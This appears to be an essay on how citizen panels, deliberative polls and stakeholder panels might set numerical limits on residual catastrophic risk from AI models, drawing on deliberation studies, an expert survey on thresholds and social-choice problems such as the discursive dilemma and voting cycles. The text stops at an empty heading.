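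Coxon objects both to the odds and to who is deciding to take the risk. He told an interviewer, in WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), that a rogue system could dominate humanity if there was even a tiny chance of its going wrong. A tiny chance can't settle the matter by itself, but his objection to who decides would hold even if the odds were good. In his resignation thread, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces, he called the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack.

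Some people inside the industry agree with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους* reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at over 10%. The tportal article *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju* recounts a 2025 television interview in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions and that nobody had elected him.

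The laboratory's neighbours face a yearly 1-in-100 chance of death, which comes to about 10% over ten years. If Hubinger's estimate is right, everyone on Earth faces roughly the same risk, which is large for each person even though it is spread evenly. On McCarthy's theory, a risk of that size would normally need each person's consent. Hansson and Frick could permit it if it improved each person's own prospects. Bostrom's calculation about longer lives suggests that it might, provided the benefits reach everyone and his assumptions hold.

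Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the odds favour operating. Each patient can decide separately about surgery, whereas superintelligence would also expose people who don't accept the risk. If one person could veto it, everyone else would lose the possible benefits, and if a majority could approve it, the risk would be imposed on everyone who objected.

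The companies' usual defence is that somebody less careful will build the technology if they don't. Coxon compared this to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which each bearer takes up to keep it from someone worse. If the prediction is true, a careful company may improve everyone's prospects by taking part, which is the kind of justification Frick accepts. But every competitor can use this defence, and the marginal-risk clauses in company frameworks have the same weakness. Coxon proposed that the companies coordinate, possibly with a temporary ban on making models more capable. The campaign group Eumans, writing in Eunews, wants public deliberation to shape the rules from the beginning, because nobody in the current discussions represents the public.

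## How citizens and stakeholders deliberate about AI risk

Public deliberation on AI has mostly taken two forms. In one, a few dozen residents drawn by lot meet for several days and write recommendations. In the other, several hundred people discuss a list of proposals and answer the same survey before and afterwards. Since 2023, organisers have used these methods to ask people about chatbots, AI agents, smart glasses and government software. Participants endorsed principles and attached conditions to particular uses, but none of these exercises produced a numerical limit on the risk a developer may impose on others.

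### From the question to the result

The wording of the question put to a citizen panel limits what the panel can decide. A state could ask a panel what probability of an AI-assisted hospital shutdown is too high for a developer to release its model. In spring 2026 Snohomish County, north of Seattle, convened a civic assembly (another name for a citizen panel) to advise its council. The idea came partly from articles by two local news organisations, according to Sanford (2026), *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County*. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the question as "How should your local government use AI?" Local leaders also wanted to know whether the county should use it at all, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). These questions concern county services and don't cover how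 dangerous a model may be when its developer releases it.

In a deliberative poll, organisers divide the question into proposals for people to rate. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2023. Its agenda had 38 proposals about chatbots, with arguments for and against. For the hospital question, the organisers might offer yearly limits of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Someone with no idea what to expect may well pick the middle one, but might have picked a much stricter limit if the list had started at 1 in 10,000.

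Next, the organisers recruit participants. For a citizen panel, they usually draw names by lot and balance the group to resemble the population. If a fifth of a state's adults are over 65, for example, a panel of 30 would keep six seats for them. Snohomish used criteria such as age, gender, background and place of residence, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

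Participation is voluntary, which greatly reduces the number of people who take part. For Meta's 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group that would answer the surveys without deliberating. The forum had 1,545 participants, fewer than one in ten of those interviewed.

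YouGov then weighted the answers by age, gender and education. If women under 35 make up 15% of a country but only 10% of the participants, each of them counts one and a half times. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and think the results apply to each country as a whole. But this weighting can't correct for the fact that people who were curious about AI or had a free weekend may have been more likely to take part. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, probably well above the share in the general population in 2023.

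The organisers also decide what participants learn. In Stanford's forums, an advisory committee checks the briefing materials and supplies many of the experts who answer questions. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the reviewers for a November 2025 forum on AI agents included two nonprofits, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, and academics from two Indian institutions. A committee like this prevents a one-sided briefing only if its members disagree with each other. Security researchers and company engineers could each write an accurate briefing on the hospital question and leave participants with very different ideas of what an attacker can do.

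Participants then alternate between small groups and plenary sessions. In the 2023 forum, the small groups met by video. Stanford's software manages the speaking queue, prompts silent participants, intervenes when someone is rude and moves the group through the proposals. Near the end, each group writes questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in the plenary. Snohomish's members spent about 40 hours together over three weekends. They began with their shared values, heard from experts, compared policy approaches and then refined their recommendations, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*.

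At the end of a deliberative poll, participants rate each proposal from 0 to 10 in a survey, and the organisers publish the averages without asking the group to agree. A citizen panel usually writes a joint text and votes on it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes an online process that falls between the two. People exchange views in an AI-assisted dialogue, and software picks out points of consensus, favouring those that appeal to people who usually disagree. A language model turns these points into draft clauses, which experts and the public revise before a final vote.

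To set a numerical limit, a panel would also need a rule for combining its members' answers. Suppose five members favour yearly limits of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 400, because the laxest answer dominates it, while the median is 1 in 1,000. Yes-or-no votes on each limit would also produce 1 in 1,000, since four of the five want a limit at least that strict and only two want 1 in 10,000 or stricter. The median is probably the better rule, because under the average one member could loosen the limit by naming a very high risk.

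### Panels and polls compared

| Method | Who takes part | What they do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen panel | A few dozen people, usually drawn by lot | Hear witnesses and deliberate for several days | Joint recommendations |
| Stakeholder panel | Nominees of firms, agencies, campaign groups and other interests | Exchange evidence and negotiate | An agreed text, or a record of the disagreement |
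| Deliberative poll | Often several hundred people, sampled to resemble the public | Discuss set proposals and question experts | Individual ratings, before and after |
| Opinion poll | Often a thousand people or more | Answer at once | Individual answers |

Members of a stakeholder panel know the subject and can sometimes commit their organisations to the result. But people without an organisation, such as next year's hospital patients, depend on others to speak for them. At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a session with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office. The group was made up like a stakeholder panel but had no power to decide anything.

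According to OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some participants thought it would be hard to set precise probabilities for AI, as regulators do for nuclear power, because AI is new and has so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The participants acknowledged that any threshold contains value judgements, which a number can hide, and they wanted the public involved in setting it.

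An ordinary opinion poll records what people think before anyone has briefed them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most Californians were worried about several risks from AI, including misinformation and weak cybersecurity, and that large majorities supported policies to reduce them. These findings are useful to a legislator deciding whether to act, but less useful for choosing between an acceptable risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 10,000, because many respondents will never have thought about that choice. In a national American survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), 31% of people had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. That survey falls between a poll and a deliberation, because it told respondents about AI's benefits and people's concerns about it but gave them nobody to discuss these with.

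Few people can spend 40 hours on a panel, and a small panel's majority can differ from the public's by chance. Suppose 45% of a state's residents would support a lax limit after hearing the evidence. A random panel of 29 would have a nearly 30% chance of containing a majority in favour, compared with about 4% for a deliberative poll of 319 people. The panel of 29 would also have more than a 20% chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by one resident in 20. Balancing the panel by age and gender reduces these errors only to the extent that age and gender correlate with people's opinions.

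A larger poll reduces this sampling error, but it gives participants less control over the agenda than a citizen panel, which can write proposals the organisers hadn't thought of. Poll participants can reject every proposal on the list but can't add their own.

### What citizens have said about AI

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Chatbots | Rated 38 proposals |
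| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,000 | How an AI model should behave | Drafted principles |
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 across the U.S. and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's AI Act | Deliberated on legal proposals |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 in the U.S. and India | AI agents | Attached conditions to high-risk uses |
| Meta and Stanford, November 2025 | 319 in the U.S. | AI glasses | Rated proposals on recording and control |
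| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 29 | The county's use of AI | Wrote 35 recommendations |

The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, came closest to addressing residual risk. Stanford ran it with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to using agents for those tasks when there were safeguards such as privacy protection and a requirement that the user give final approval, as Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports.

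This is a judgement about residual risk of a sort, since the participants were willing to accept the risk that remained with the safeguard in place. But they didn't say how much risk could remain. As long as the user has to approve each payment, an agent could prepare one payment in 1,000 for the wrong account, or one in a million, and meet the condition either way. The user can also avoid the risk by not using an agent, while someone whose hospital is attacked doesn't have that choice.

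The forum on AI glasses did deal with risks to other people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that opposition to glasses that record without the wearer's involvement rose from 55% to 73%. Many participants worried about bystanders who might not want to be recorded. Participants also considered who should decide how AI glasses are used in public, rating each option separately. After deliberating, 68% supported leaving it to individuals, 39% supported government rules and 24% supported letting companies decide. Support for having no rules in public fell from 36% to 24%.

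These answers give little support for letting companies set their own limits, but they are weak evidence of what people want for frontier models. Someone who wants social norms to govern how people wear glasses may still want a government agency to control a system that can help make a pathogen.

The poll on Colorado's AI Act concerned an actual law, which regulated software that makes predictions and decisions about people. Participants discussed the law's effects on work, healthcare and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The state had repealed and replaced the Act by the following June (Rose, 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*). Deliberation on a specific legal text can go out of date quickly, while deliberation on general principles lasts longer but leaves more for officials or companies to interpret.

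*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes how 1,000 people drafted a "constitution", a set of general principles for AI, in an exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. A principle such as "avoid helping people to cause serious harm" (an invented example) would get wide agreement because it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. The Collective Intelligence Project has since held a round of its Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations, on what people want from AI agents. Its announcement, *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, covers what leeway and limits agents should have, and how to trade convenience and speed against privacy and oversight.

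Snohomish's 35 recommendations cover subjects such as transparency, privacy, environmental effects and human oversight. KNKX reports that council members will consider making them law. The National Civic League wrote that 40 residents began work in early May, but later accounts give 29 members. If eleven people dropped out, the group that voted may have been less representative than the one the organisers drew.

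The organisers of these exercises didn't ask participants to set a numerical limit for developers, and nobody did. Companies wanted advice on products, and the county wanted advice on its own services. The exercises therefore give no direct evidence on whether ordinary people could agree on a figure such as 1 in 10,000, or on how strict their figure would be.

### Who experts think should set thresholds

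*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should set the limits, among other questions. The team worked with the OECD and researchers at Oxford to run the survey in September and October 2024, and 166 of the 379 experts they invited responded. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), although not everyone answered every question.

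| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |

Stakeholder panels were the only option with clear support among the experts. The questionnaire's example of such a panel included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, so it would be very different from a citizen panel drawn by lot. The experts also wanted input from the general public, but rated it lower (0.66) than input from academics (1.43), AI companies (1.12) or the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

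Most of the people invited belonged to the OECD's network of experts, who come from government, business, universities and civil society. These sectors would nominate most members of a stakeholder panel, so it isn't surprising that they like the idea. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative.

The experts' answers about how to justify a risk threshold seem at first to conflict with letting affected people help set it, because it would be odd to involve people and then disregard what they prefer. Cost-benefit analysis scored 0.59, about the same as expert opinion (0.63) and limits from other industries (0.61), but the summary chart's item for "people's preferences" scored −0.02.

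In the full questionnaire, the item concerned people's *revealed* preferences, meaning the level of risk they seem to accept in common activities such as driving. This is essentially the method Starr proposed in 1969. An expert can doubt this method and still care a great deal about what people think. None of the 98 statements concerned basing a limit on the views people reach after hearing evidence, so the survey doesn't show that experts prefer cost-benefit analysis to deliberation.

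A stakeholder panel could use cost-benefit analysis. Its members might commission a calculation, debate the value of a life and how much weight to give large disasters, and then choose a limit. The experts agreed more strongly about who should decide than about any way of justifying the decision, so they would probably support setting up a panel and then disagree about what it should do. They were also neutral (0.00) on a statement that strict rules blocking the release of any system above a risk threshold should be avoided because current risk estimates are unreliable.

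The OECD held a public consultation on its website alongside the survey and received comments from 45 participants, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They could raise points the survey had missed, but an open call for comments attracts people who already follow the subject. It also lacks the balanced sample and organised discussion of a deliberative poll.

### What deliberation adds

Supporters of deliberation argue that people give better answers after learning about a subject and hearing the other side. Results from the glasses forum partly support this. The share of participants who could identify the correct description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what a language model's "hallucinations" are (false statements that sound plausible) rose from 38% to 55%. Knowledge of how AI models learn improved less, from 40% to 47%. Only 13% could identify the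 data that language models use, up from 12%. Stanford's researchers concluded that participants had learned definitions but not necessarily how AI works.

A panel on hospital shutdowns would need the second kind of knowledge if it had to judge whether a filter will stop a determined attacker. It would need much less of it to decide how bad a shutdown is, or how small its chance should be. An assembly that spends 40 hours on one question might also learn more than people who must get through a long list of proposals.

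The forum helped people form opinions. Opposition to automatic recording rose by 18 percentage points, while the share with no opinion fell by about nine points, the share in the middle by six, and the share in favour by only two. An opinion poll would have missed most of this change. These are net figures, so some individuals may have moved in other directions, but undecided people seem to have reached a view more often than supporters changed sides.

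Some of the change in participants' opinions might have happened anyway, for instance because of something in the news, so the organisers also survey a control group. Suppose support for a strict limit rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% among the controls. The effect of deliberating is the 15-point rise minus the five-point rise, or ten points. Chang and colleagues used this method for the 2023 forum. For the glasses forum, Stanford compared the two groups' opinions beforehand but did not report how the controls' opinions changed, so its figures don't isolate the effect of deliberating.

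Subtracting the control group's change in opinion from the participants' change can still mislead when many invitees don't take part. In 2023, 39% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the final survey. People who choose to spend a weekend discussing AI may be more willing than others to change their minds about it.

Participants also tended to view AI more favourably after deliberating. Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025 provide ten before-and-after comparisons across nine countries, and in all ten the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Better information may explain this, but so may the choice of briefing materials, and a company that sells AI has an interest in the result. The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* summarises a paper by Malkin and Alnemr on deliberative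 projects commissioned by technology companies.

Participants' views depended about as much on the date of the forum as on the deliberation. In the United States, 54% took a positive view at the end of the 2023 forum, but only 38% did at the start of the 2025 one. Deliberation raised this to 47%, still below the 2023 figure. A limit that one panel sets may therefore need another panel's approval a few years later, even if the technology hasn't changed.

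Another argument for deliberation is that ordinary people know things that experts and companies don't. Siu, who helps run Stanford's forums, thinks diverse groups can raise questions that a company's staff would miss. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* adds that competing companies may overlook problems that ordinary people care about. In the glasses forum, for example, participants opposed automatic recording in general but pointed out that it could help people with disabilities, who would otherwise have to keep granting permission. Meta's engineers may well have thought of this already, so the example doesn't prove that the participants discovered anything.

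Local knowledge would probably be most useful for listing harms and judging their severity. A nurse may know that her ward can manage without electronic records for an hour but not for a day, which would help an analyst who assumes that every shutdown is equally bad. She is unlikely to know how many criminals will try to get past a model's safeguards. The panel would have to rely on security experts for that estimate, which would still be uncertain.

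Deliberation may also make people more willing to accept a decision. Of the 319 participants in the glasses forum, 87% found the event valuable and over 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, although 20% thought the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. But a limit on AI risk has to be acceptable to millions of people who weren't in the forum, and their trust is harder to measure.

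Rose, a former Meta employee who worked on the company's forums, cites Taiwan. Its former digital minister, Audrey Tang, found that trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the government introduced new digital tools and changed how it communicated with citizens. Other events in those six years, including a change of government and the pandemic, make it hard to know how much public participation contributed to the rise. Rose also cites decades of research in which citizens' assemblies improved trust in public institutions, but the studies that Laux and colleagues reviewed were less encouraging.

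Rose mentions another survey, in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to deal with guardrails for AI. If that is right, the public might accept a limit from an independent scientific body as readily as one from a citizen panel. Researchers could test this by telling some people that a citizen panel had chosen a limit of 1 in 10,000, telling others that independent experts had chosen it, and comparing how many in each group accept it.

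## When deliberation gives inconsistent answers

A citizen panel can contradict itself even if every member reasons well, because of how it adds up their votes. Two panels can also hear the same evidence and choose very different risk limits. A better voting rule can stop a panel from contradicting itself, but it can't make two panels agree, and some disagreement between them may be reasonable.

### A majority that contradicts itself

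Suppose a panel of three must judge whether a new model's residual risk is acceptable. The members agree to call it unacceptable if and only if two claims are true, that the yearly chance of mass-casualty misuse exceeds 1 in 10,000 and that a chance above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. They vote as follows.

| | The chance exceeds 1 in 10,000 | A chance above that is unacceptable | This risk is unacceptable |
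|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent. Ben thinks the chance is high but would tolerate it, and Chloe wouldn't tolerate a chance that high but thinks the real one is lower. Yet the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The developer could cite the last column as permission to release the model, and its critics could cite the other two as grounds for stopping the release.

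In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call this inconsistency the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a contract was valid, and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only a minority accepts both claims and so finds the defendant liable.

Another of their examples is closer to residual risk. Three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points, so all three vote against the guard. But each point has the support of the other two employees. If the votes on the separate points decide the matter, the company buys the guard even though all three owners voted against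 it.

This result isn't rare. If three people each choose at random among the four possible ways to vote on two premises, the group contradicts itself in 6 of 64 cases, about 9%. For a very large panel, the figure approaches 25%. Real people don't vote at random. Someone who thinks misuse is likely may also be less willing to tolerate it, and a panel whose members' answers are correlated in this way will contradict itself less often.

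Inconsistency can also arise between votes held months apart. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A regulator could get similarly inconsistent answers by asking a panel about the limit in January, the probability in June and whether to release the model in September.

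List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group answers if it accepts any combination of individually consistent votes, treats all members alike and decides every proposition in the same way. A panel therefore has to give up at least one of these properties.

### Voting on the premises only

The panel could vote on the two premises and accept whatever follows from them. In the example, the panel would find the risk unacceptable, although two of its three members think otherwise. This rule suits residual risk fairly well, because risk managers are supposed to set the limit separately from the estimate. It also lets an outsider see why the panel reached its decision.

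However, the members must first agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's conclusion may be another person's premise. A doctor who is certain that her patients need the model may trust that belief more than any probability, and reason backwards from it to a higher limit. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their views. Ben wants the model released, and if he knows that only the premises count, he can get his way by pretending to think the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

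A panel could instead endorse only what a large majority supports. With three propositions, List and Pettit's result requires more than two-thirds, or at least 21 members of a panel of 30. This prevents contradictions but may leave the panel without an answer. In the example, no proposition or its denial has that much support, so the panel would endorse nothing, and the developer's own limit would presumably stay in force. A chair with the power to resolve contradictions could always produce an answer, but would have more say than the other members.

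The members could also keep talking. If a security expert convinces Chloe that the chance does exceed 1 in 10,000, she votes yes three times and the contradiction disappears. This can work without full agreement if the members can stand in a line with the supporters of each proposition all at one end. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then on the majority side of every vote, so the majority's answers are as consistent as hers.

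### Three limits that beat each other

In a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare their dilemma with established results on combining preferences. The classic problem there is the voting cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in the 18th century. Suppose the same panel must choose between a lax limit of 1 in 1,000, a middle one of 1 in 10,000 and a strict one of 1 in 100,000.

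| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Strict | Lax | Middle |
| Ben | Lax | Middle | Strict |
| Chloe | Middle | Strict | Lax |

Ana and Chloe prefer the strict limit to the lax one. Ana and Ben prefer the lax limit to the middle one. Ben and Chloe prefer the middle limit to the strict one. Whichever limit the panel picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

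The order of the votes then decides the result. If the panel first compares lax with middle and puts the winner against strict, strict wins. If it starts with strict and lax, middle wins, and if it starts with middle and strict, lax wins. The limit introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

The inconsistency arises because Ana prefers the lax limit to the middle one. She may believe that only the strict limit would protect anybody, and that the middle one would burden developers and reassure the public without preventing much harm. This view is unusual but hardly irrational. If she preferred the middle limit to the lax one, the middle limit would beat both others.

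A panel that must produce a number could take the median of its members' favourite limits, which here is the middle limit. But two of the three members prefer the lax limit to the middle one. The median is certain to be a majority's choice only if people like a limit less the further it is from their favourite, a pattern political scientists call single-peaked preferences.

If three people rank three risk limits at random, majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or just under 6%. Cycles become more likely with more people and more options. Several researchers argue that they are rare in practice, though others dispute this.

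### Whether discussion prevents cycles

Discussion could make cycles less likely by giving people a shared idea of what the choice is about. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, illustrate this with electricity. Participants may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Once they see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, those who care most about the environment will probably rank wind first, gas second and coal last. Few people will rank gas last, and a cycle can only occur if some do.

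List and colleagues tested this idea with nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues. Participants ranked three to five options on each issue before and after deliberating. For each issue, the researchers found the largest share of people whose rankings were single-peaked along the same ordering of the options. In the panel of three, this share is two-thirds, because Ben's and Chloe's rankings fit the order from lax to strict and Ana's doesn't.

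On average, the share rose by ten percentage points. But agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. Participants seem to have come to see the choice in more similar terms while still preferring different options.

The effect was stronger among participants who knew more at the end. Their share rose by 15 points, compared with five for those who knew less, which suggests that learning contributed. An experiment in the New Haven poll supports this. Half the participants discussed the local airport before the sharing of property taxes, and half did the reverse. The results indicated that most of the improvement came from the discussions, not from what people had read or heard beforehand.

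These findings are only partly encouraging for setting limits on AI risk. The possible limits run from lax to strict, and List and colleagues found the largest improvement on a similar issue, tax sharing, where the options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing. But they found no average improvement on the three issues that people had already argued about in public: the Australian republic, the British monarchy and the New Haven airport. On those issues, the rankings of the less informed participants fitted a common order less well after deliberation. The dangers of AI are now a prominent political issue in the United States, so a panel there may gain less from deliberation than Texans did when they considered how utilities should generate power.

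The evidence is also narrower than thirteen issues might suggest, because six of the nine polls were about electricity in Texas. If a panel had to choose between a limit, compulsory insurance and a ban on publishing model weights, it would find no obvious order among those options.

### Juries that award money

So far there has been only one panel. If discussion reliably led people to the best available answer, different groups given the same evidence should reach similar answers. Courts offer a way to test this, because different juries can hear the same case. In the United States, juries sometimes order a company to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and are added to the victim's compensation.

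Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Each person first made an individual judgement, and the jury then discussed the case and tried to agree on an award. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favoured before discussion. In more than a quarter of the juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had initially favoured.

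Discussion also made the awards more erratic, even though high and low figures within a group should partly cancel out. Suppose six jurors start at $0, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $5 million. The median is $250,000, and it would be the same if the last juror had said $50 million. But if the last juror persuades the others, the whole jury moves to $5 million or $50 million, depending on which number that juror happened to think of.

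Sunstein and colleagues attribute the upward shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award, such as the need to send a rich company a message, are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When people rated the severity of the punishment on a scale instead of naming a sum, discussion pushed high ratings up and low ratings down.

Two people who feel equally angry may name very different amounts of money, because the scale has no upper limit. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, conclude that these amounts express attitudes more than economic preferences, and find that they vary more than other measures of the same attitude. Limits on probability have a similar problem at the low end of the scale, since a limit can always be set lower. Two panels could agree that an AI-assisted epidemic must be "extremely unlikely",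 but one could set the limit at 1 in 100,000 and the other at 1 in 100 million.

Organisers could reduce this variation by offering a short list of limits, each compared with a familiar risk, although the list would influence the result. It is also hard to predict whether discussion would make a limit stricter or looser. Arguments for protecting people from a plague may have the same advantage over arguments for saving a company money. If so, panels would choose stricter limits than their members first wanted. But in Stanford's forums on AI, participants often became more favourable to the technology, so the direction probably depends on the question and the briefing.

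### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further that way after talking to each other. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie studied it with about 60 people in ten small groups from Boulder, Colorado, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

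The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the gap between the cities widened considerably. The views of members within each group also became more alike. Each group could therefore have left thinking that discussion had produced a sensible consensus, while groups in the other city were reaching the opposite one. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would reach the same conclusion.

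Sunstein (2000) explains polarisation partly by the arguments people hear. In a group where most members favour strict rules, most of the arguments will too, and even a fair-minded listener will move in that direction. People also adjust what they say to avoid looking out of step. Suppose one city's residents start with a median limit of 1 in 20,000 and another's with 1 in 5,000. After each city's residents spend a weekend discussing the limit among themselves, the medians might be 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, widening the gap from a factor of four to a factor of a hundred.

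Deliberative polls have a much better record. Sunstein accepts that the groups run by James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the method, don't systematically polarise. He credits their unusual setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims on each issue. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports a study, with a control group, in which more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend deliberating on five national issues. Republicans and Democrats who deliberated moved closer together on policy and came to dislike each other less.

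Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one deliberation from Fishkin's work, support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. They then saw evidence that these immigrants pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates. For these participants, the discussion seems to have corrected factual beliefs that their opinion depended on.

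Fishkin's polls differ from the Colorado groups in at least three ways: they mix people with opposing views, give them balanced briefings and use trained moderators. It is hard to know how much each difference affects the results. If the mixing matters most, a panel drawn from one city could polarise no matter how good its briefing was. A national panel would avoid that problem within the United States, but the views of an American panel and a German panel could still move apart.

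A poll that narrows the gap between parties also may not give the same result if repeated. Republicans and Democrats could converge on an acceptable risk of around 1 in 1,000 in one poll and around 1 in a million in another.

### The same question for several panels

The nine polls that List and colleagues studied include something close to a repeated trial, in which six Texas utilities each commissioned a deliberative poll in their own region about how to meet the demand for electricity. But the polls used three different sets of options, so if one region chose conservation and another chose wind, the difference might come from the options, the region or the discussion.

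A cleaner test would draw several panels from one population, give them the same briefing and witnesses, and keep them apart until they had decided. Some panels would disagree by chance, so only disagreement beyond the level expected from chance would count against deliberation. If 45% of informed residents would support a lax limit, two separate panels of 29 would reach opposite majority decisions about 40% of the time, even if discussion changed no one's mind. For two polls of 319 people, the figure is about 7%.

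Such a test would be useful before a government gave a panel's number legal force. If five panels chose limits between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, an official could defend picking a limit in that range. If the limits ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the law would depend mostly on which panel the government happened to convene.

### One in a million

Even when panels agree on a number, it may not mean much, because people respond weakly to the size of very large and very small numbers. Kahneman and colleagues list insensitivity to scope, meaning the quantity at stake, as a standard feature of answers given in dollars. In a well-known survey they discuss, different groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Respondents probably pictured one exhausted bird covered in oil and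 based their answer on how the picture made them feel, regardless of how many birds were at stake.

Supporters of such surveys blame poor questionnaires, or reply that the first few thousand birds may matter more than the rest. The second defence is harder to accept for human deaths. Suppose one panel limits the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people to 1 in a million, and another panel sets the same limit for an attack that kills 100,000. The second panel has accepted a hundred times as many expected deaths, perhaps without meaning to.

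Small probabilities cause the same difficulty. Given the neglect of probability that Sunstein describes, "1 in 100,000" and "1 in 10 million" may both sound tiny to a panel, which might then approve whichever figure the briefing proposed. But regulators and companies would apply the figure literally, and the stricter one would require safeguards a hundred times more effective.

How much harm a risk limit allows also depends on its unit. As a yearly risk to each person on Earth, "1 in a million" allows thousands of deaths a year, but as the yearly chance of a single disaster with 1,000 deaths, it allows an average of one death every thousand years. If the limit applies to each model separately, a hundred models together could bring the chance of such a disaster close to 1 in 10,000.

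Organisers can at least make the numbers easier to picture. Over 50 years, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 amounts to about 5%, which sounds much more worrying, and a yearly chance of 1 in a million amounts to 1 in 20,000. Organisers can also check whether participants are responding to the numbers. Half of the small groups could set a limit for an attack with 1,000 deaths and the other half for one with 100,000. If both halves chose the same limit, the organisers could present both results in the plenary session and ask participants whether they stood by their answers.

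### Mistakes and reasonable disagreement

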